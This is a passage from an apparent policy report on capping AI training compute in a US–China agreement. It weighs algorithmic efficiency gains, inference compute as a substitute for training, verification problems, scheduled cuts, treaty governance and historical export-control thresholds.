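The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that its advantage was 77-fold at the amounts of compute typical of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. Somebody who tested it only in small runs would have seriously underestimated it. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, developers could use whatever gains a new method offers at that scale, but never the extra gain it might offer at 10^28. What a cap allows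 therefore probably grows somewhat more slowly than the history of uncapped training suggests.

Progress at the frontier also has several causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster improvement in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That improvement reflects more compute, new training methods and more computation when the models are used, so an efficiency rate would cover only part of it.

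The falling price of using AI is another figure that would be wrong to use as g, because it describes the cost of running a finished model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Using 13 for g would imply that each power of ten lasts less than 11 months. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower margins, and neither makes a training run of 10^26 operations more productive.

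### Whether a cap slows the search for better methods

If finding better methods takes large experiments, a cap on training runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. In their reconstruction, 88% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) come from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text. Other methods of this kind may look useless in a small test, so researchers could miss them without a large one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

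Tom Davidson accepts the mechanism but expects a small effect. He illustrates his rough guess at how AI companies estimate their gains with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency has grown by a factor of 3.3. Part of that gain exists only because the company used more compute in 2026. To exclude that part, the company would have to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. A limit based on the lower rate would still fall by a factor of ten every two and a half years.

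Davidson was writing about a world in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. A cap on single runs is much looser. Companies could buy as many chips as they liked and carry out thousands of experiments below the limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two main inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

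If a cap led a company to double its research compute by moving compute from one giant run into experiments, the formula implies that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37%, which would make the drift worse. But the cap could also delay the discovery of methods that only work at very large scale, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

Every gain in the 2024 estimate came from models trained before 2024, when no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so a limit of 10^26 would not have stopped any of the experiments behind the threefold figure. A limit of 10^24 would restrict research more, although companies have made some progress with far less compute. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according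 to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. Eight H100s perform only about 10^19 operations in an hour, though the winning methods may not help much at a scale ten million times larger.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed on how much research speed depends on compute. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI had caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half, which he thinks favours rules that restrict research compute. Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, treats the same findings as evidence that more labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a compute shortage. He thinks a shortage could still appear later.

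If AI systems take over more of the research, labour will grow much faster than the supply of chips. In the formula above, ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast. A limit on the size of a training run does little to prevent this speedup.

### The time a fixed limit buys

A cap would still restrain the developer with the best methods, compared with what it could otherwise build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about 4.5-fold a year. With efficiency growing threefold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If a developer started at a cap of 10^26 operations, its largest run after three years would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^27, 91 times less than the roughly 2.5 × 10^29 it would have reached without the cap. The capped model would be much better than anything the developer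 had at the start, but much worse than the model it could have built without the cap.

A fixed cap therefore mostly delays dangerous models. Suppose again that models become dangerous at the level that 10^28 operations would reach with today's methods. The table gives the number of years until a developer who now trains with 10^26 operations reaches that level.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Without a cap | With a fixed cap of 10^26 | Delay |
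|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1 years | 6.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 1.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 2 years | 0.8 years |

The table assumes that the cap leaves the efficiency rate unchanged and that developers could otherwise keep multiplying their compute by 4.5. If a shortage of chips or electricity would have slowed them anyway, the cap has less effect.

A delay of two to four years could be valuable if the governments used it to learn how to control such models or to agree on a better limit. But both governments could calculate in advance when the agreement would stop being worth keeping, and the threat of ending it would then deter little. At tenfold growth, the delay is too short for much of a bargain, since negotiating and ratifying the agreement could take longer.

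### Secret and shared advances

The calculations so far have assumed that both countries train models equally efficiently. If American and Chinese laboratories use the same published methods, each government can tell from its own models roughly what the other's largest permitted run can produce. As those methods improve, the limit allows more capable models, but the gain is the same for both countries, so neither falls behind by keeping to it.

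Suppose one country's laboratories have a secret method that is three times as efficient. Their run of 10^26 operations produces a model that the other country would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match, which the agreement forbids. Inspectors who counted every operation correctly would report that both sides had complied. The lead is larger than a state would gain by exceeding the cap by 50%, but the other country would have no grounds for complaint under the agreement.

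The rival could worry without knowing about any such method. Three years into an agreement, a government that thought the other side's efficiency had grown between 2.1-fold and tenfold a year would estimate the effective compute of a legal run at anywhere from 9.3 × 10^26 to 10^29 operations, a hundredfold range. Outside analysts can estimate the number of operations in a large run to within about a factor of two, so better chip inspection would reduce the smaller of the two uncertainties.

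Such doubts weaken the incentive to keep a limit. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that gained little from mutual restraint could tolerate only a short delay in discovering a breach. A government that suspects it is losing under the cap is in about the same position, even if it is wrong.

A cap also gives laboratories more reason to keep secrets, because methods and data become the main way to get ahead when everyone may use the same number of operations. Companies already guard them closely. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and had to weigh that drawback. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. The two curves show something about American progress,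 but neither was published with the amount of compute used.

Beijing may know less about American models than Washington knows about Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish figures that let analysts work out the compute behind their models, and leading American companies mostly withhold such figures. But the Americans cannot tell how much of a strong Chinese model's ability comes from distillation.

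Sharing every advance would remove the suspicion, but published methods also help companies in other countries and volunteer networks that pool computers over the internet, which an agreement between two governments may not cover. Publication therefore keeps the two countries level while bringing dangerous models within reach of more people.

Proposals for slowing AI development differ on how to handle algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms, and inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. If this worked, g would stay close to 1 and the fixed limit would keep allowing about the same capability. MIRI admits it is gambling that illicit research would not get far enough to matter. The inspectors would also have to read the training code, which laboratories protect even more carefully than their compute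 figures.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence to 2040. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress but requires the ideas themselves to be public. When the group announced the plan on a forum, one commenter objected that if the ideas were public, somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman system on modest hardware. He proposed limiting advanced research to people with security clearance and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

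Another participant asked how the deal could remain stable after that. Both governments would have the efficient method, and each could secretly run it on a modest number of chips. The agreement would survive only if each feared the resulting system enough to refuse to run the method, even while suspecting that the other had. He called that a significantly harder condition to meet than those for signing the agreement.

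## Capability gained from computing after training

A government at the limit can gain capability without waiting for better algorithms by using more computation each time it runs a model it already has. This computation, called inference compute, does not count toward a cap on training.

### Longer answers, repeated attempts and more copies

A model with a trillion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or five seconds on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Developers can often improve the answer by letting the model run for much longer. A reasoning model can correct its mistakes before answering. An AI agent can run a program, read the error message and change the code, repeating this thousands of times if necessary.

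Developers can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. If each independent attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Someone still has to identify the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that either works or crashes and hard for medical advice. Repeated attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

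Running a million copies for a million customers produces more answers, but each answer is no better. The extra copies matter to the economy, and they would let a criminal attack more computer networks at once. But if the model cannot break into a particular network, attacking others at the same time doesn't help. (Copies that divide up a large project or check each other's work are somewhere in between.)

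Using more compute per task after training can improve a model's answers, but it leaves less compute for other tasks. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it afterwards. If each copy uses 100 times as much compute per task, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

### How a small model could match a large one

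Ord's case against training thresholds starts from research on how the two kinds of compute trade off. Ten times as much inference compute often improved performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. Ord picks a value in between, which gives the rule of thumb

equivalent training compute ≈ training compute × m^0.7,

where m is the factor by which inference compute per answer increases. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer. The model performs like one trained with 10^24 × 10^2.8, or 6 × 10^26, operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Neither the EU's threshold of 10^25 nor the American ones at 10^26 would cover it. The developer does not need to spend this much on every question either. It could give a few important tasks 100,000 times the usual compute and answer everything else normally.

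The exponent is the least certain part. Ord's range of 0.5 to 1 would put the same model anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28, and one of the two studies behind the range used board games. Ord also expects the gains to vary a lot by task, with the largest on tasks where software can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

Ord's main caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference compute doesn't help. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much compute would probably waste most of it. But OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model without performance levelling off, and Ord noted that laboratories were quickly finding ways to raise the compute level at which techniques plateau.

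As a repair, Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Ord concedes that this is more complicated and leaves fewer bright lines. It would also be hard to use between rivals:

- Leading developers now give nearly all their models this kind of post-training, so the lower threshold would in practice replace the higher one.
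- The extra training can take very little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so a laboratory could do it after inspectors had checked the main run.
- A site too small for satellites to pick out can finish a run of 10^24 operations.

Counting inference toward the limit would not be simpler, because a legal model could then become illegal by giving longer answers.

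### Where the gains stop

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since tested how far the gains go. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again.

| Benchmark | Usual maximum (tokens) | Maximum tested | Average gain (percentage points) | Models still improving at the end |
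|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

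The two large gains are uncertain. Each has a margin of error of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also use a lenient standard for "still improving", which covers any curve that rises by at least one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and nine without it, so people who cannot check answers should expect smaller gains.

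The clearest gains are in hacking. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the longest task a leading model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about two hours to 14. On a trillion-parameter model, 50 million tokens take at most 10^20 operations, a millionth of the compute in a 10^26-operation training run. That is about 70 hours on one H100, which costs $125 at $1.80 an hour.

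Further progress quickly requires much more computing. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks. Longer jobs also need more tokens, from thousands for something a person does in a minute to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

Other models stop gaining much earlier. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, stops improving at 112,000 tokens on search tasks. Ord's caveat therefore still holds for some models and for tasks such as medical advice, but it has become much weaker for leading models on work that software can check, including breaking into computers.

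### A stronger model from a smaller run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Tripling the small amount of post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling the much larger amount of pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches an earlier one with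 $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 operations, well above the 6.4 × 10^25 that Epoch AI had earlier inferred from benchmark scores. If GPT-5 used about a ninth as much compute, as in the illustration, it took 1.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI may have used considerably more than that on post-training, but GPT-5 probably stayed below 10^26. A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 but probably allowed GPT-5, the stronger model.

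OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more good training tasks, and competition left no time for this. An Epoch AI data analyst told Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster" (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than to develop GPT-4.5.

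Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and a company could then keep increasing it only by enlarging the whole run. It predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Little public evidence has appeared since. Epoch AI projects from earlier trends that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, but in July 2026 it still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run. The steep fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss since February 2026 is consistent with larger runs, though better methods could also explain it.

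If companies have gone back to larger training runs, they presumably think inference cannot fully replace training. A cap on training compute would then still reduce the capability they could reach, but by less than the size of the forbidden runs suggests.

Using inference compute in place of training compute also makes training compute harder for a rival to estimate. Epoch AI does not infer the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the scores also depend on how much compute the models use to answer. A strong new Chinese model might come from a training run above the cap, or from a legal run and a lot of inference.

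### Inference that feeds the next training run

Developers can also use inference to make better training material. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the Google company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Ord describes the method:

1. A model looks at a position and estimates which moves are good and who is winning.
2. A search program calls the model thousands of times to examine possible continuations, so the two together play much better than the model alone.
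3. The combined system plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. DeepMind trains the model to predict, without searching, what the combined system would have played.
5. The improved model goes back into the search, and the cycle repeats.

Within 72 hours of starting training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days the gains had levelled off. With search, the final system was rated 5,185, against a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. The model itself now had much of the ability that had first required heavy inference.

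A language-model developer could do something similar by having a model reason at length, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training the next model to reach them more directly. Ord thinks this might produce very rapid progress but says it is not at all clear that it would work. Unlike Go, most of what people ask language models to do has no exact rules or definite winner.

A cap restrains this loop if the two governments count reinforcement learning and synthetic data toward the total. But a company also generates large amounts of text for paying customers, and it could later train on the most successful answers. A crude rule that counts every operation on a model would include the operations that produced those answers. Under that rule, however, a trillion-parameter model would reach 10^26 operations after writing 50 trillion tokens, even if nobody trained it any further. The governments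 could instead stop counting when a company releases a model, but then a laboratory could release one early and do the rest of its work outside the count.

Monitoring equipment can currently distinguish training from inference by their different patterns of computation, but Ansari warns that this may become harder as their designs converge.

### What heavy inference costs

The amplified model in Ord's example would need about 14 hours of H100 time for each answer, assuming it had a trillion parameters and used the chip as efficiently as training does, which inference often doesn't. Each answer would cost $25, compared with a quarter of a cent for an ordinary one. Serving the public this way would take far more chips than any company has, and a rival would notice the data centres this required.

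A site of 1,000 H100s that looks like a supermarket could produce about 1,700 such answers a day. Inference is also easier to spread over many locations than training, because separate questions don't need to share data. So a rival could see a country preparing to use amplified models throughout its economy, but could easily miss a government agency using one on a few hundred problems.

Companies also run large amounts of inference in the ordinary course of business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that its compute that year was split about evenly between research and serving customers. The half that served customers could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. An observer who saw those chips running could not tell how much compute each answer received.

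Training is a one-off cost, whereas inference costs recur with every use. Ord approximates the total compute a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, C_post the post-training compute, d the number of questions and I the tokens per answer. With 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, running the model overtakes pre-training after 10 billion questions. Beyond that point, a company that makes every answer ten times longer pays nearly ten times as much in total, whereas a tenfold larger pre-training run costs only about three times as much. For a government with one very important question, the recurring cost hardly matters, since it could generate trillions of tokens before inference became a large part of the total.

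These costs are also falling. OpenAI's chips will do more inference next year than this year, and newer models need fewer tokens. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than o3 while using 50–80% fewer output tokens.

A weak base model limits the gains too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of language models to estimate the best scores that a given amount of pre-training allows. It estimated that a model pre-trained with 10^24 operations could score at most 54% on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test. The versions date back to 2022, so models with the newest post-training may already do better. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model family, on a packing puzzle. The smallest model's results varied much more between attempts, so it relied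 more on having many tries.

A base model's strength depends on more than its training compute. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. As post-training improves, a model trained with the same 10^26 operations will probably benefit from more inference before its performance levels off.

### Rules for inference

Ansari reviewed three threshold regimes in September 2026: those of the EU and the United Kingdom, and the revoked American order. None of them attaches any duty to inference. The thresholds in the American state laws also count only training compute.

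To fill the gap, Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how people run models. Fifteen already have some commercial basis, mostly because AI companies need them for billing and security. Companies already count the tokens in each request, identify customers, limit their usage, filter outputs and cut off accounts. Others are further from use. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, could show that an answer came from a declared model without revealing its parameters, but producing one for a leading model is still far too slow.

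These tools would help a government regulate companies and their customers. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 inadequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, and the other three only partly effective: secure chips that certify what they ran, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and usage limits. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked seven of the mechanisms. The main reason for the low scores is still convincing. Nearly all the mechanisms rely on whoever runs the model being honest, and the United States and China would each doubt the other's honesty.

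A fixed limit on inference would also permit more capability over time. Ansari points out that as algorithms improve, a given ability takes less compute to run, so monitors that look for today's pattern of heavy use will increasingly fail to detect that ability.

### What a training-only limit still restricts

Even if inference could fully make up for the missing training computation, a cap would reduce how widely a country could use its best models. The table is based on a model trained with 10^26 operations and Ord's exponent of 0.7, with no plateau. It accounts for the extra computation needed to run a larger model, which has more parameters.

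| Model to match | Extra inference per answer | Answers from the same chips, compared with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 27 times | 12% |
| 10^28 | 720 times | 1.4% |
| 10^29 | 19,000 times | 0.2% |

The 12% in the first row becomes 3% with an exponent of 0.5 and 32% with an exponent of 1. Any plateau in the capability gained from computing after training would restrict the capped country further, especially in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

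This restriction has some value if the main fear is that very capable AI will spread through the economy and the armed forces faster than governments can adapt. It does much less against a state that wants to break into one important network or solve one weapons problem, because that state needs only a few answers and can test them.

Computing after training also benefits the two countries unevenly. If both stop training at 10^26 operations, the number of chips each has largely determines how much capability it can add to its models afterward. This would strengthen a Chinese objection that a cap on single training runs leaves the American lead in chips untouched.

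## Lowering or re-indexing the number over time

If legal runs of 10^26 operations keep producing stronger models, the two governments will eventually want to change the number. But a conspicuous number is useful because it settles where to stop, and every change reopens that question. The governments could agree on all the reductions in advance, let a joint body decide them, redefine the limit to account for better training methods, or keep the number and restrict research on algorithms instead.

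### Cuts fixed in advance

In a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called on governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rule. He did not specify a starting cap or how quickly it should fall.

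A treaty would need both to lower the cap and to re-index it. Suppose it set the cap at 10^26 operations in 2027 and cut it tenfold every two years. The negotiators would make every decision at the start, before anyone knew how fast algorithms would improve, so they would argue mostly about how fast to lower the cap. The table shows how many operations it would take with 2027 methods to match a legal run in 2033, when the cap would be 10^23.

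| Yearly gain in efficiency | With a fixed cap of 10^26 | With a tenfold cut every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8.6 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 | 2.2 × 10^30 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 10^32 | 10^29 |

If efficiency triples each year, the schedule holds capability nearly constant. At the slowest rate in the table it cuts capability more than tenfold, and at the fastest it lets capability grow a thousandfold. Even if efficiency does triple each year, a run on the day before a cut is worth nine times as much as one just after the previous cut. Laboratories would therefore schedule their biggest runs just before each cut and keep the resulting models, which helps the country with more chips to spare.

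A schedule could make the limit more two-sided. A cap of 10^26 would at first restrain only American companies, but a cut to 10^25 in 2029 would restrain Chinese companies too. However, the United States would give something up two years before China did. China could stay in the agreement while the cap did not restrain its companies, then leave just before the first cut.

The main weakness of lowering the cap is that violations become harder to detect. By 2031 the cap would be 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can reach in a month at a site that satellites cannot identify. By 2035 it would be 10^22 FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can reach that in a week. They warn that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

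Scheduled cuts have worked elsewhere. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s, and its members later brought forward a complete phase-out. Manufacturers had substitutes, though, and a tonne of the chemicals did the same damage in 1996 as in 1987, so negotiators didn't have to guess how much more harmful a tonne would become.

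### Leaving the changes to a joint body

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a technical body led by a Director-General revises the thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so the old threshold returns if either rejects the change.

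That default favours whichever country gains from drift. A government whose laboratories had a secret, more efficient method could veto every cut without explaining why. The emergency power doesn't help much. A run of 10^24 operations takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s, so a laboratory could wait out the 30 days and lose about as much time as one run takes.

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the cap even if both Washington and Beijing objected. A country that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would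 first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Either government seems unlikely to sign a treaty with these terms.

The two governments could instead reverse the default, so that a scheduled cut takes effect unless both vote to postpone it. Either one could then keep the limit falling by vetoing a delay. A state could still refuse to comply, but it would have to break the agreement openly, which is more embarrassing than blocking a proposal in committee.

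Any joint body would also need evidence of algorithmic progress. MIRI wants inspectors to monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations partly to track any progress that occurs despite the treaty, and the website version would have officials test the resulting models. Monitoring and testing would give better evidence than published efficiency estimates, but they would not reveal methods that a laboratory kept out of its monitored runs. Regular revision also makes the limit less prominent, since a committee's next number need not be round.

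### The supercomputer limits

The United States kept revising a numerical limit on computing during the 1990s. It restricted exports of supercomputers, which countries such as China and Russia could use to design nuclear weapons, and defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which exporters needed a licence. From 1996, the figures are for civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China and Russia. Military buyers in those countries had a lower limit until August 2000, when a single limit replaced both.

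| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | 3-fold |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

Most of these dates and values come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, Congressional Research Service, 2006). The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling each year, because ordinary computers kept getting fast enough to reach it. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

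To keep pace, President Clinton told his advisers in July 1999 to review the technology every six months (Clinton 2000, *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*). Four more increases followed in the next 30 months. Congress had required the President to justify each increase and wait before part of it took effect. The wait was six months until October 2000, when Congress cut it to 60 days. The wait for the increase that Clinton sent to Congress in July 1999 ended at about the time he announced the next one.

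Officials set the thresholds according to what the industry was about to sell. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because manufacturers expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But the controls applied to single machines, and buyers could already link ordinary ones that needed no licence into a cluster that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The auditors therefore concluded that the controls were ineffective.

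In January 2002 the Bush administration raised the limit to 190,000 because it wrongly expected ten companies to sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors within months. GAO auditors asked all ten, and *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was making such a server in May 2002. The others planned to do so later or not at all. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not done its own study of foreign supply.

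Even allies disagreed about the changes. When the United States loosened its controls in 1993, Japan, the other main producer, protested that the United States had acted alone. The United States wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS under the two countries' supercomputer agreement, but Japan would accept only 1,500. The 2002 increase went ahead without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that coordinates such controls. State Department officials feared that this would make it harder to agree on controls for other exports.

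MTOPS was also a flawed unit. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become very good at, and so overstated some computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also overrated clusters of ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers at once and mattered more for weapons work. In April 2006 the Commerce Department adopted a new measure that counted only high-precision operations and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the 0.3 a rough approximation. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. Officials set it there partly because China, one of the limit's main targets, had already built clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

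The Wassenaar states also agreed to raise the new limit in December 2009, in 2011 and in 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) record the 2011 and 2015 agreements.

These limits on selling computers were agreed among suppliers, so they offer little evidence of whether two rivals would respect a shared cap. They do show that regular revision can make a number hard to predict, since nobody could have guessed 12,300 or 28,000 without knowing Intel's production plans. Some old figures were also forgotten. When the government converted the rules to the new measure in 2006, one control still started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s.

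All seven revisions also raised the number, as the computer industry wanted. A cap on training would have to be lowered, against the wishes of the companies it restricts.

### Chips built to fit the limit

American limits on AI chips show how quickly companies adapt to a precise numerical limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that were both fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged exactly 600, and a month later Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its exchange rate cut to 400. It then turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way. Both modified chips did the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as the originals, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

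A year after the first rule, the department dropped the data-exchange criterion and adopted two measures. The first was a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, and the second was that product divided by the chip's area. A chip escaped the new controls if it scored below 2,400 on the first measure and below 3.2 on the second. Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368 and 2.9, compared with the H100's 15,840 on the first measure. Neither measure covered memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 anyway, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant licences.

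Nvidia designed a chip to score 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. This is partly reassuring for a cap, because it shows that the company takes the threshold seriously. Laboratories would probably do the same and train many models with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the cap. Outside analysts can estimate a run's compute only to within a factor of two, so they could not tell these runs from illegal ones. Laboratories would also work on improving whatever the cap did not count, as Nvidia did with memory.

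Washington could close the loophole in a year because it made the rule alone. Under a shared cap, the country whose companies had found the loophole would have to agree to close it.

### A limit in effective compute

The governments could keep the number at 10^26 but apply it to effective compute instead of raw operations. A legal run could then achieve no more than 10^26 operations would have achieved with the best published methods of, say, 2026.

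Inspectors would need to measure how efficient a developer's methods were. They could run the developer's training code on a small test model until it reached an agreed loss, then compare the compute it used with what a published 2026 method needs. If the 2026 method takes 10^22 operations and the developer's takes 2.5 × 10^21, the developer's method is four times as efficient. A planned run of 3 × 10^25 operations would then count as 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the limit of 10^26. The largest legal run would be 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

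Adjusting the limit for training efficiency deals with secret advances more directly than any of the other repairs. If one country's laboratories had a method three times as efficient, they would have to cut their runs to a third of the size, and their lead would disappear. The treaty would also keep its familiar number.

The testers would have a great deal of power, however, and both governments would have plenty to dispute:

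- A small test can miss much of a method's advantage, as it would have with the transformer, so the choice of test would change the result.
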